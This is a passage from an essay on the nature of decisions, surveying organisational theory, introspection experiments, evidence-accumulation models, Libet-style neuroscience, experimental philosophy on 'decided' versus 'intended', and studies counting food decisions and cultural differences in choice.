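They also argue, less convincingly, that individuals can act without commitment. One of their examples is a knee that jerks when a doctor taps it, but a reflex isn't intentional. Another is unplanned murder, from which they conclude that people can murder without deciding to. But a killer who planned nothing may still have hesitated for a second and then decided.

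Langley and colleagues' example of a new factory is harder to answer. The minutes of a board meeting record the decision to build it, but the company's owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site. They suggest that she made the real commitment and the board only recorded it. Bergstra would say that the owner had an intention and that the decision came later. The visit explains why the company built the factory there, while the board's approval allowed its staff to sign contracts. Until then, the owner could have changed her mind without anyone having to reverse anything. The disagreement may just be about which event to call the decision.

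*Organization Studies* published two replies to Mintzberg and Waters. Andrew Pettigrew, in "Studying Strategic Choice and Strategic Change", treated single choices as parts of longer processes of change. Richard Butler, who had worked with David Hickson on a study of 150 decisions in 30 British organisations, wanted to keep the concept of a decision but accepted, in "Decision-making Research: Its Uses and Misuses", that researchers could misuse it. In *The Concept of Decision*, Chia (1994) later criticised attempts to replace "decision" with words such as "action" or "change". He thinks people use decisions to divide up a continuous flow of experience, and "action" and "change" would presumably divide it up too.

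Hervé Laroche takes a middle position in *From Decision to Action in Organizations*, where he calls decisions social representations, or shared ways of understanding what happens. People in organisations believe that decisions exist, and this belief affects how they behave and interpret events. So even if nobody decided to build the new car, a researcher who ignored decisions would miss part of how the company works. For example, once the consultants name a sales director as the person who decided, her colleagues may promote or blame her for it.

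An example from Bergstra fits Laroche's view well. He thinks a small organisation can run on commands and informal rules, without decisions. Dutch firms above a certain size must have a works council, which represents the staff. The council and the management discuss matters in terms of decisions, so a firm that gets a council may have to introduce formal procedures for making them.

But a record may describe a decision that nobody made. *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making* (2010) compares a company's board to a historian who interprets an outcome as the result of a series of decisions, although the people involved seldom saw them as separate choices. Bergstra refuses to infer decisions from outcomes. If people evacuate a building in an emergency, he says, it doesn't follow that anyone took a decision to evacuate it. By his definition the record must come before the action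 and help bring it about, so a report written after the new car was on sale could not make the clay model a decision.

### Three judges

Even when a group follows a clear procedure and records the result, the decision may not match what its members think. Suppose three judges hear a case in which a supplier is suing a shopkeeper, who must pay only if the two had a valid contract and she broke it.

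| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she break it? | Must she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the first two questions and then applies the law, it will order her to pay, although two of the three judges think she shouldn't have to. If it votes directly on whether she must pay, she wins. But the panel then can't explain its ruling by what most judges believe, because most think there was a contract and most think she broke it. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

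The panel can even order her to pay when all three judges believe she owes nothing. Suppose she must pay only if her breach also caused a loss, and each judge rejects a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement then passes by two votes to one, so the panel finds that all three are met.

Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued from such cases that a group can have attitudes of its own, which don't simply follow the majority of its members on each question. Someone who thinks that all decisions are mental can give a more modest explanation. Each judge decided how to vote on each requirement, then decided to sign an order that the rules called for. "The panel decided" is shorthand for these separate decisions. No judge believes that the shopkeeper owes money, but people can intend to do something without thinking that the facts call for it. A referee, for example, may award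 a goal because the rules leave him no choice, while privately believing that the ball never crossed the line.

We can remove the intention too by imagining that the judges send in their votes separately, and a clerk's computer applies the law and issues the order before any of them has seen the totals. The shopkeeper must still pay, and her lawyer will probably tell her that the court decided against her, even though nobody formed an intention to make her pay.

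This is a good case for the idea that some decisions have no matching mental act, but it isn't clearly a decision by Bergstra's standards. Bergstra thinks a small board can have intentions even when its members differ, so judges who meet, argue and sign the order together might qualify. Judges who vote separately and never learn the totals are much less like such a board. A record isn't enough for him, because a person or small group must also intend the decision to achieve something.

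### Decisions that nobody hears of

The most obvious objection to the public-commitment view is that people make decisions silently. A smoker who resolves one night to stop in the morning, and tells no one, has surely decided something, but he has no official role and has left no record. Bergstra allows for secret decisions, such as one known only to a few ministers, but even these have a recorded outcome and people it is addressed to. He finds it implausible that a person acting alone, without any technology or social organisation, can take decisions at all.

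Bergstra softens this by treating "decision" as a matter of degree. An event with every feature in his definition scores 1, and one with only an outcome scores 0. He also says that adopting a plan is like making a promise to oneself, and that no sharp line separates it from deciding. If the smoker wrote "no more cigarettes" in his diary, he would at least have a record to consult when he is tempted on Tuesday. But most people would say that he had decided before he wrote it down.

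The best reply is that Bergstra wants his definition to be useful for running organisations, not to describe how people talk, and he offers it to readers willing to set aside their earlier intuitions. An auditor can check who signed the closure order, in what role and after what consultation, but not what the head of libraries resolved in bed. Organisations that want to prevent fraud or share responsibility therefore have good reason to care about recorded decisions, and they can call the smoker's resolution a plan or an intention instead.

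This is a reasonable defence of a technical term, but renaming what the smoker did doesn't explain it. Bergstra also can't leave it aside entirely, because his first condition requires the decider to have explicit intentions. The head of libraries must come to intend the savings, and presumably the closure, before she signs the order. She may have formed those intentions by an act of her own, or they may have emerged from months of reading reports. The signed order looks the same in either case.

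## The search for a moment of decision in experience and in the brain

A signed order can't show how the head of libraries came to intend the closure, but her experience or her brain might. On the mental-act view, there should be a moment when an unsettled person becomes settled. Mele takes deciding to be momentary, so the change should be quick. Defenders of the no-separate-act view can also accept a quick change, but they expect it to follow from the weighing, or from chance if there is a tie, without the person doing anything further.

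The selection and public-commitment views make no such predictions, so experiments on experience and the brain bear mainly on whether deciding is an act.

### What people notice when they decide

William James described five types of decision in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In the type he calls reasonable, the arguments gradually settle clearly in favor of one course, and the person adopts it without effort. She feels free but "almost passive", as if the reasons did not come from her will.

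Sometimes no reason wins. A person who is tired of hesitating may let some accident tip the balance and go along with it. Or she may find herself already acting on an impulse, and feel more like a cheering spectator than someone in charge. Grief or fear can also end deliberation abruptly, by making a trivial plan seem worthless. James's last type is the only one in which she feels that she tips the balance herself, with both options still in view and a painful sense of what she is giving up. He calls this feeling "the slow dead heave of the will".

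James thought that the great majority of decisions involve no effort. He suggested that people overestimate how many do because, while deliberating, they feel how hard it would be to decide at that moment. When the decision later comes easily, they wrongly remember having made the effort.

These descriptions fit the no-separate-act view fairly well, but an act needn't feel like an effort. Raising a finger is an action, and it usually takes no noticeable effort. The reasonable type is harder to reconcile with the mental-act view, because in it people feel nearly passive, not just relaxed. Shepherd's version of that view can accommodate this, since he allows that a clear judgement may produce an intention by default.

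Albert Michotte and E. Prüm tried to observe choosing under controlled conditions in 1910. Wheeler's *An Experimental Investigation of the Process of Choosing* (1920) describes their method. Michotte and Prüm briefly showed trained observers cards with numbers on them and asked them to choose, for a serious motive, between adding and subtracting the numbers, or between multiplying and dividing them. The observers reported a "feeling of mental activity" that they could not analyse further and that was closely connected with a consciousness of themselves. Michotte and Prüm insisted that this feeling was different from an awareness of muscular strain.

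That result strongly supports the mental-act view, but Raymond Wheeler didn't find the same thing. He and eight other trained observers at Clark University made more than a thousand choices between 1913 and 1915. In one series, they saw two pictures and chose one to hang in their room. In another, they chose between two pieces of music, and the experimenter played the one they chose. They could reject both options. Immediately after each choice, they dictated what they had experienced.

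They reported tension in the face, throat and chest, changes in breathing, spreading warmth, and images of moving towards the option they chose. All of them agreed that anything they might call a feeling of mental activity consisted of these kinds of bodily sensations and images. The tension began before they saw the options, and they took its complete relaxation as a sign that they had chosen.

Wheeler suspected that observers who reported an unanalysable feeling had mistaken an interpretation of their experience for the experience itself. But he was one of his own observers, and all of them worked in the same department and already knew the earlier reports. Michotte and Prüm could have accused them of the same mistake, and neither group could check its reports against anything else. Michotte later agreed with the behaviourists' criticism of introspection.

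Even if Wheeler was right about the experience, choosing might still be an act. Raising an arm is an act, even though the experience of raising it may also consist only of sensations and images.

### Evidence that builds up to a bound

Later psychologists relied less on what people report and more on how quickly and accurately they respond. In one common model, a chooser accumulates evidence until there is enough of it. Suppose an observer watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether they are drifting mostly left or right. Let x be the balance of evidence so far, with positive values favouring right and negative values favouring left. In each short time dt, it changes by

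dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the average rate at which the evidence favours right, dW is a random step that averages zero, and s is the strength of this noise. The observer answers "right" if x reaches the upper bound, +a, before the lower bound, −a, and "left" if it reaches −a first.

If x starts at 0 and the dots really are drifting right, the chance of reaching the correct bound first is

1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

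The formula can be derived from the quantity exp(−2vx/s²), which starts at 1. The drift tends to lower it and the noise tends to raise it by exactly as much, so its average stays at 1. It ends at exp(−2va/s²) if x reaches the correct bound and at exp(2va/s²) if x reaches the wrong one. Only one pair of probabilities for the two bounds gives an average of 1, and solving for that pair gives the formula.

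The average time to reach a bound is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), or a²/s² when v is zero. With s = 1, some values are:

| Drift v | Bound a | Chance of reaching +a first | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Doubling the bound makes the observer more accurate, but decisions take about two and a half times as long. In the last row, the dots favour neither direction, but the noise still eventually carries x to a bound. A shopper could end up with one of two identical tins in the same way.

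Michael Shadlen and his colleagues looked for something like x in the brains of monkeys. In an experiment that Jamie Roitman and Shadlen published in 2002, two monkeys watched moving dots and, as soon as they were ready, looked towards the target in the direction the dots were moving. The researchers recorded from 54 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain that is active before eye movements. When a monkey was about to choose the target that a neuron responded to, the neuron's firing rate climbed, and it climbed more steeply when more of the dots moved in the same direction. Just before the eye movement, the rate reached about the same level however many dots had moved together.

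We would expect this if the neurons tracked x and the monkey responded when x reached a bound. But the neurons may reflect the choice without causing it. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) temporarily silenced this area in monkeys and found little effect on their choices, whereas silencing an area that responds to visual motion made the monkeys much less accurate.

It is also unclear what the monkey has settled when x reaches the bound. A monkey that looks right has in effect both judged that the dots are moving right and settled on looking right, and the task never separates the two. In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), Andrew Sims and Marcus Missal propose extending such models to intentional action. On their account, perception-like images drive a variable like x towards a state that represents what an outcome would involve for the senses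 and the body. If they are right, something like accumulation could lead the diner to choose the stew as well as to form a belief about it.

### Is reaching the bound the decision?

For some scientists, the decision is the moment when x reaches the bound. Arbora Resulaj and colleagues made this view harder to accept in *Changes of Mind in Decision-Making* (2009). Three people watched moving dots and moved a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. On a small fraction of trials, the person started towards one target and then switched to the other. These switches corrected more mistakes than they caused.

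Since the dots had vanished, the swerves couldn't be responses to anything new on the screen. Resulaj and colleagues proposed that, because the brain takes time to process what the eyes see, it was still processing some of the evidence when the hand started moving. In their model, this late evidence continues to change x after x reaches the first bound, and the person switches targets if x then reaches another bound on the opposite side.

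If reaching a bound is deciding, these people decided on the left target and a fraction of a second later decided on the right one. That is possible, since Weisberg could decide to go to Paris and then change his mind. But his first decision lasted long enough for him to buy tickets, and it is doubtful that someone whose hand was already turning round had ever settled on the left target. Perhaps reaching the first bound only started the movement, before the person had made up her mind. The model fits the swerves equally well whether or not reaching the first bound was a decision.

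In other activities, there may be no bound to reach. Seng Bum Michael Yoo, Benjamin Hayden and John Pearson argue in *Continuous Decisions* (2021) that researchers have focused too much on choices between two fixed options. They define continuous decisions as choices from a continuum of possible responses, made over a period in which the response can always be revised. For example, a footballer chasing an opponent keeps adjusting her speed and direction, and each adjustment affects where the opponent runs next. Yoo and colleagues suggest that control theory, which engineers use to steer and regulate machines, may describe such behaviour better than economists' theories of choice.

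Mele could say that the footballer decided once, to chase her opponent, and then guided her run. This seems a natural description, and it means that continuous decisions aren't really counterexamples to his view. But it also means that a scientist who finds no moment of decision in her running hasn't yet looked for the kind of decision Mele has in mind.

### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet's experiment gave people no evidence to accumulate. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked six students to flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, though most of one student's recordings were unusable. Each student watched a spot of light that moved like a fast second hand, circling a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

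Libet and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to record the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity that begins before people move voluntarily. It is hard to see in a single trial, so they averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time. When the students reported no planning, the change began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they reported that the wish to move came only about 200 milliseconds before. In series where they had planned some of the movements, the change began about 800 milliseconds before the reported wish.

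Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act. This conclusion is often debated for its implications about free will, but it also matters here because it seems to identify when a decision occurs.

It is doubtful that the students were reporting decisions, though. Libet and colleagues described the experience to them as an "urge", "intention" or "decision" to move, and the students usually chose "wanting" or "urge". Three of the five reported that some of their movements had surprised them, because they hadn't noticed any urge beforehand. By agreeing to take part, the students had presumably already decided to flex their hands at some point, so they had only the exact moment left to choose.

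In the volume that Feltz and colleagues edited, Mele describes taking part in a similar experiment. He noticed no urges, intentions or decisions to flex, so he silently said "now!" just before each movement and timed that instead. He thinks of the "now!" as expressing a decision to flex at once. But because he had to invent something to time, his experience is poor evidence that everyone else is timing the same event.

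Later work also cast doubt on Libet's clock method. In *What Is the Intention to Move and When Does It Occur?* (2023), Antonella Triggiani and colleagues, including Mele and several neuroscientists, reviewed attempts to time conscious intentions. They agreed that the readiness potential begins before the reported intention, but concluded that the method is inaccurate and may mislead, and that the time of conscious intention remains hard to determine.

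### What the early activity might be

Mele argues in the same chapter that even accurate reports wouldn't place the decision at the start of the readiness potential. The early activity might be preparation for a movement, imagining one, or a cause of a later urge or decision. An experiment by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller supports this argument. Their participants saw a letter that indicated which hand to use, then heard a tone. In one condition they always had to press a key after the tone, and in another they decided at the tone whether to press it, aiming to do so about half the time. Brain activity before the tone was no different when they went on to press the key than when they didn't.

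In a second version, in which participants also chose which hand to use, muscle activity began about 150 milliseconds after the tone. If they decided to move after hearing the tone, the decision took less than 150 milliseconds to reach the muscles. So it seems unlikely that Libet's students decided 550 milliseconds before their muscles became active.

Other studies seem to find decisions even earlier. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press several seconds in advance, but were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As Mele says, the person may have been leaning only slightly towards one button. Itzhak Fried and colleagues used electrodes inside the brain, and could predict an impending movement with more than 80% accuracy from 700 milliseconds before the time at which people said they felt the urge to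 move. Even this doesn't show that the person had already decided, because brain activity that helps cause a decision may predict it reliably before it is made.

The same problem arises for decisions not to act. Libet thought that people could consciously stop a movement in the last 150 milliseconds or so before it began. In *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard asked 13 people to choose freely between pressing a key quickly and briefly holding back, and found that earlier brain activity predicted which they would do. This challenges the view that holding back has no prior cause, but the activity may have made one choice more likely without being the choice itself.

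### Noise that looks like preparation

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 2012 that most of the readiness potential isn't a sign of an earlier decision at all. They used an accumulator like the one for moving dots, but with a leak:

dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak, with rate k, pulls x down more strongly as x rises, and c is the strength of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. If the threshold for moving is higher than I/k, x can cross it only through a chance run of upward steps, so the person moves at unpredictable times.

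Researchers who study the readiness potential line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Every recording in the average therefore comes from a trial in which x has just reached the threshold. Before that, x was usually lower, so the average rises smoothly towards the movement even if no plan builds up in any single trial. Similarly, a river's average level before its floods would show the water rising, even though most similar rises don't end in a flood.

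To test the model, Schurger and colleagues sometimes interrupted people with a click, which was their signal to press the button at once. They expected the quickest responses when x happened to be near the threshold already, and the recordings were consistent with this. They also asked participants to report when the click came just as they were about to move, and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total.

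Schurger and colleagues place the decision at the threshold, roughly 100 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active and after the average time at which people report wanting to move. This helps Mele, because Libet can't show that people decide unconsciously if they haven't decided by the time they report wanting to move. But it doesn't help Mele show that they perform an act of deciding. In this model, the person agrees to move at some point, and noise then determines when. This closely fits Strawson's description of setting oneself to do something and waiting for the result.

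Mele acknowledges that he picked his moments arbitrarily and that noise may explain why he said "now!" when he did. He could add that noise influences many actions without making them any less actions, just as the music influences when Sue swivels her hips. This raises the problem of control again, and finding the moment when x reaches the threshold doesn't solve it.

### When the choice matters

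Flexing a wrist at no particular time is a clear case of picking, so we may learn little from it about decisions people make for reasons. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared the two directly. They showed 18 people pairs of charities and asked them to press a key for the one they preferred. In some trials, the choice determined which charity could receive a $1,000 donation. In others, both could receive $500 whichever key the person pressed.

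The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the choices that mattered. Maoz and colleagues explained this with a model in which random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices, while a preference between the charities drives the others.

If this result holds up, the readiness potential can't be the brain's way of deciding, because people decided without it which charity should get $1,000. Extending Libet's conclusions to decisions such as which flat to take would also be risky. However, scalp electrodes pick up only some brain activity, so those participants may have prepared for their choices in ways the electrodes did not detect. Maoz and colleagues also still treated a choice for reasons as accumulation up to a bound, which fits either side's account of deciding.

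### A switch from listening to commitment

Recordings of many neurons at once provide better evidence for a moment of decision, because they allow researchers to examine individual choices without averaging hundreds of them. For *Transitions in Dynamical Regime and Neural Mode During Perceptual Decisions* (2025), Thomas Zhihao Luo and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons in rats' frontal cortex and striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select movements. During the recordings, the rats heard streams of clicks from the left and the right and had to turn towards the side with more clicks.

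At first, the clicks largely determined how the activity changed. Then the activity rapidly switched to a different pattern and developed mostly on its own. Luo and colleagues proposed that the rat committed to a side at this switch, and they estimated when it happened on each trial. The switch came at widely varying times and wasn't tied to the start or end of the clicks or to the rat's movement. Only clicks before the switch affected which way the rat turned.

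This fits the mental-act view much better than anything in Libet's recordings does. The rat quickly goes from being open to evidence to being closed to it, at a time that an observer couldn't identify from its behaviour. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that settling is always too gradual to date, even in principle. Holton's tentative choices, which grow stronger and weaker as a person's judgement changes, may still be gradual, because choosing a flat isn't much like counting clicks.

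Weighing evidence and settling on a choice may also depend on different parts of the brain. In *A Neural Mechanism for Terminating Decisions* (2023), Gabriel Stine and colleagues recorded from monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area built up gradually, but neurons in the superior colliculus, a structure that helps control eye movements, fired in sudden bursts. When they inactivated part of the superior colliculus, the build-up lasted longer and the monkeys took longer to choose. The bursts therefore seem to help end the weighing.

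These results leave little reason to doubt that settling can be a distinct event with its own causes, at least in simple tasks, but they don't show whether it is an act. Someone who compares deciding to arriving can say that the brain has a mechanism for ending deliberation, much as a train has brakes, and that the animal does nothing further when the mechanism operates. Defenders of the mental-act view can reply that the mechanism's operation is the animal's act of deciding, since every action involves some mechanism in the brain.

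To make progress, an experiment would have to vary what people control. Experimenters can already ask people to favour speed over accuracy, which lowers the bound in the accumulation model. But lowering the bound only affects when someone settles, while the evidence and the noise determine what she settles on. Shepherd thinks people can also form an intention at will when they see that it is time to stop deliberating. If so, two people with the same evidence and the same bound might differ in whether they settle, because only one of them uses this ability. Nobody yet knows how to recognise its use in a recording, because that would require an independent way to tell an intention that someone forms from one that she merely acquires.

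## What ordinary speakers count as a decision

People say all the time that someone has decided something, judging by what the person did, knew and said, even though nobody can yet pick out an act of deciding in a brain recording. Mele and many of his opponents assume that anyone who decides to do something comes to intend to do it. Researchers can test this assumption against how people use the word "decide", although that usage can't show whether deciding is an act.

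### The reluctant chairman

John McGuire challenged this assumption in *Can one decide to do something without forming an intention to do it?* (2016). In his story, the vice-president of a company asks the chairman to approve a new program that will increase both profits and CO2 emissions. The chairman wants the profits, but he doesn't want the emissions, because the company has a good reputation for environmental responsibility. After careful consideration, he tells the vice-president to go ahead, and both profits and emissions rise.

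McGuire asked one group of people how far they agreed that the chairman decided to increase the emissions, and another how far they agreed that he intended to. The first group agreed more strongly. McGuire concluded that "deciding to do something" doesn't mean the same as "forming an intention to do it".

People sometimes talk this way outside experiments. Suppose a man accepts a work trip that falls on his wedding anniversary, and his wife says, "So you decided to miss our anniversary." She means that he went knowing he would miss it, not that he went in order to miss it.

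One story is weak evidence for a claim about what a word means, so Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues ran five more studies with adults in the United States for *Deciding Without Intending* (2020), and registered their plans in advance. In the first, 209 people read McGuire's story and rated both statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), with four other statements about the chairman in between. When "decided" came first, it averaged 5.87 and "intended" averaged 3.63. When "intended" came first, "decided" averaged 5.43 and "intended" 4.28. So people generally agreed that the chairman decided to increase the emissions, but on average they were close to neutral about whether he intended to.

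Nolte and colleagues worried that these people meant only that he decided to start the program and knew what it would do. The form gave them no way to say so. So in the second study, 104 people had to pick the better of two descriptions. In one, the chairman decided to start the program and knew it would cause environmental damage. In the other, he decided to start the program and decided to cause environmental damage. A second pair of descriptions had "intended" in place of "decided".

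This time only 12 people said he decided to cause the damage, and 7 said he intended to. About 88% denied both. Once people could say he merely knew about the damage, nearly all of them did, and the difference between "decided" and "intended" almost disappeared.

Someone who picks the better of two descriptions may think that both are true, so this result may be weaker evidence against McGuire than it looks. The wording had also changed from "increasing emissions" to "causing environmental damage", which sounds much more like an accusation, and people may have been reluctant to say that a man with mixed feelings decided on it.

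In the third study, 106 people could tick every description that applied to the chairman. Sixty-one ticked that he decided to increase emissions, and only 14 ticked that he intended to. But the list didn't include deciding to start the program, so the original worry applied again.

The fourth study dealt with this better. In it, 105 people answered questions about what the chairman decided to do, what he intended to do and what he was responsible for. For each question, they could tick starting the program, increasing emissions, both or neither. Ninety-eight said he decided to start the program, and the same number said he intended to. Forty-three said he decided to increase emissions, and 23 said he intended to.

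Nolte and colleagues call this result mixed. More than half the participants said he neither decided nor intended to increase emissions, and the difference between the two words wasn't statistically significant in their full model. They also point out that 24 people said he decided to increase emissions without intending to, which is about what random ticking would produce. That comparison doesn't mean much, because people who agree almost unanimously about the program aren't ticking at random. A more informative comparison is with the only 4 people who said he intended to increase emissions without deciding to.

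The fifth study used five stories. About 50 people read each one and answered yes or no. In one story, Mike is driving Maria to a work dinner and wants to take a road with a view of the sunset. Maria warns him that they will be late. He thinks about it and replies that he would take the faster road, but the sunset would be behind them. They see the sunset and arrive late. Of 53 people, 45 said that Mike decided to arrive late, and 26 said that he intended to.

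Across all five stories, 73.2% of the 261 participants said the character decided to do the thing in question, and 47.5% said the character intended to. A higher percentage said "decided" than "intended" in every story, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In a story about a captain, only 29% said "decided" and 19% said "intended".

| Study by Nolte and colleagues | People | Said "decided" | Said "intended" | Said "decided" but not "intended" |
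|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: pick the better description | 104 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 3: tick all that apply | 106 | 58% | 13% | 46% |
| 4: tick program, emissions, both or neither | 105 | 41% | 22% | 23% |
| 5: five stories, yes or no | 261 | 73% | 48% | 30% |

These results make it hard to maintain that the two words are interchangeable in ordinary English. But Nolte and colleagues go too far when they write that across a wide range of cases people are "overwhelmingly inclined" to attribute deciding without intending. In the fifth study, 79 people said that the character decided to do it but didn't intend to, while 112 said that the character did both. How much more often people attribute deciding than intending also depends heavily on how the experimenter asks.

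### Blaming someone or describing their mind

People who say that the chairman decided to increase emissions may just be holding him responsible for the increase. If so, we can infer little about his state of mind from what they say, except perhaps that he knew what would happen. The wife's remark about the anniversary seems to assign responsibility in the same way.

However, participants in the third and fourth studies also answered a question about responsibility. More of them said that the chairman was responsible for increasing emissions than said that he decided to increase them (80 compared with 61 in the third study, and 81 compared with 43 in the fourth). So at least 38 people in the fourth study held him responsible for the increase without saying that he decided on it, which means they weren't using "decided" as just another word for "responsible".

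Perhaps "decided" does describe something in the chairman's mind, but covers more than his aim. He weighed the emissions against the profits when he gave his instruction. Hieronymi describes deciding as settling the question of whether to do something. The chairman arguably settled two questions together, whether to start the program and whether to accept higher emissions, though he intended only to start the program. Similarly, Mike settled whether to arrive on time when he chose the road with the view.

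A study could separate these explanations by varying how much the chairman thinks about the emissions. Suppose he knows that they will rise but never thinks about them. If people use "decided" to describe what he settled, fewer of them should say that he decided to increase emissions. If they use it to assign blame, at least as many should say so, because a chairman who doesn't consider the environment is hardly less to blame. None of the five studies tested this.

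Asking people why they answered as they did probably wouldn't help. In an earlier story by Joshua Knobe, a chairman who cares only about profit approves a new program. When the program harms the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps the environment, most deny that he helped it intentionally. According to *Telling More Than We Can Know About Intentional Action*, people are highly inaccurate about which features of the story their judgements depend on. They may be no better at explaining why they say that a chairman "decided".

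Mele can answer McGuire by saying that the chairman made one decision, to start the program, and that people loosely describe it by a result he accepted. The fourth study gives Mele some support, since nearly everyone said that the chairman decided to start the program and fewer than half said that he decided to increase emissions. On this reply, "decide" has a strict use and a loose one, and Mele's theory is about the strict one. That seems a reasonable defence, but it means he can't rely on ordinary speech only when it supports him.

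The selection view more easily explains why some people said the chairman "decided" to increase emissions. He selected an option that came with both profits and emissions, so in a sense he selected both. But it is then puzzling that so many people said he decided to start the program and denied that he decided to increase emissions. They must have required more than selection, such as some interest in the result or some thought about it.

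### Two hundred decisions about food

If people disagree about what the chairman decided, they probably have trouble counting decisions too. In a well-known study, *Mindless Eating*, Wansink and Sobal (2007) asked 154 people how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day, and the average answer was 14.4.

The same people then estimated how many decisions they made at a typical meal about when to eat, what to eat, how much, where and with whom. Wansink and Sobal multiplied these estimates by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person reported having in a day, and added up the results. The new average was 226.7, which was 212.3 higher than the first. They took the difference as a sign of how many decisions people make without noticing.

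The claim that people make over 200 food decisions a day became popular. *Food Decision-Making*, a review of how weight and age affect what people eat, states it as fact.

Much of that total comes from the multiplication. Someone who eats or drinks ten times a day and answers "four" to each of the five questions is counted as making 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 decisions. If she answers "one" each time, the count is 50. Nobody watched her eat, so the count depends on her answers, and a small change in how she understands the questions can change it by 150.

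Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, criticised both the number and the thinking behind it. They attributed the difference between the two totals to the subadditivity effect, people's tendency to give higher estimates when they consider the parts of something separately. For example, someone might guess that she looks at her phone 30 times a day, but reach 80 if asked separately about messages, news, maps and the time, which wouldn't mean that she looked at it 50 times without noticing.

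*The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the critique, says that Wansink lost his academic position and had 18 articles retracted. The food study isn't one of them, and Claassen and her colleagues object to its design without alleging misconduct.

It is also odd to call the extra decisions unnoticed, because the same people gave the numbers for them a few questions later. They more likely changed what they were counting. A woman who agrees to meet a colleague in the canteen at noon has settled when, where and with whom she will eat. Asked about her day as a whole, she may count this as one decision, but in answering the follow-up questions she may count three. Neither answer seems wrong, because nothing about the lunch shows where one decision ends and another begins.

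Wansink and Sobal saw part of this problem. In a 2006 draft of their paper, they say that many people wouldn't count deliberating in front of a vending machine as a food decision unless they bought something. That looks like an undercount, because someone can decide not to buy a chocolate bar, just as Magic Johnson decided not to take a shot. But if she walks away still undecided because her train has arrived, she hasn't made a decision.

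The number of decisions a person makes in a day would vary widely depending on the theory of deciding used. Mele wouldn't count drinking a habitual cup of coffee as a decision if the drinker was never unsure about it, but Powell's broad notion of a decision could include it. Bergstra, who requires a recorded outcome, might not count any of the day's meals as involving a decision. Claassen, Mata and Hertwig complain that existing theories of decision-making give researchers little guidance on what to measure.

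They propose a working definition and want researchers to combine several methods. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives examples of the decisions they mean, such as choosing between salad and pasta or whether to skip a serving, and mentions diaries, observation and digital tracking as methods. Better methods would improve on multiplying guesses, but a person who keeps a diary of her decisions still has to know which events to write down. A camera can record that she took no second helping without showing whether she considered one.

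### Twelve actions, eight choices or four

The food study couldn't separate how people behave from how they count decisions, because each participant had a different day. Krishna Savani and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone do the same things. In one of their experiments, described in *Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?* (Markus and Schwartz, 2010), each participant completed 12 actions, such as sitting down in one of four empty cubicles, taking a pen or a pencil, and filling out one of several forms. The experimenter then asked how many choices they had made. European Americans said eight, while Indians said fewer than four.

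On the selection view, everyone made twelve choices, because each action meant taking one alternative over others. Neither group counted that way, which is unsurprising, since few people have a reason to prefer one empty cubicle to another, and many would sit down without considering which to take. But the large difference between the two groups' counts for the same actions needs explaining.

The difference between Americans and Indians seems to extend beyond how they think about themselves and what they remember. In *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (Savani, 2010), a dissertation on the same research, Americans who watched a video of an actor spending time in his apartment again identified more choices than Indians did. Markus and Schwartz also report that Indians who had spent more time in the United States counted more actions as choices, as we would expect if people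 learn this way of describing behaviour. But those who stay longer may have been different to begin with.

Savani found that the difference was larger for important real-life decisions, which Americans were even more likely to see as choices and Indians even less likely. So the Indian participants weren't just leaving out trivial actions like taking a pen. *What Counts as a Choice?* reports that they were also more likely to call an action a choice when it involved responding to other people. In Savani's dissertation, this made no difference to the Americans.

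Markus and Schwartz explain the pattern by what choosing means in each setting. Middle-class Americans learn to treat choices as expressions of an independent self, so they look for choices everywhere. In settings where people think of themselves mainly in relation to others, a good action often responds to what others need or expect. If this explanation is right, an Indian and an American participant could agree on everything that happened in the cubicle and still disagree about how many choices there were.

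People may see a choice even when there is only one option. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Savani and colleagues gave participants a single option, some thought they had a choice and others didn't. Bergstra's tenant, who is offered only one flat, may likewise feel that taking it is up to her.

These studies asked about choices, whereas Nolte and colleagues asked about deciding but tested only people living in the United States. Their results may not hold for English speakers elsewhere, and there is even less reason to assume they hold for speakers of languages that draw different distinctions between deciding, choosing and intending.

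Research on choice is also relevant to whether people say "decided" because they blame someone. In some experiments, participants watched a film of a person at home. Some pressed a button whenever he made a choice, and others pressed it whenever he touched an object. They then judged how responsible people were for misfortunes such as illness, divorce or losing a job. Markus and Schwartz report that looking for choices made European Americans hold the victims more responsible, but did not have this effect on Indians.

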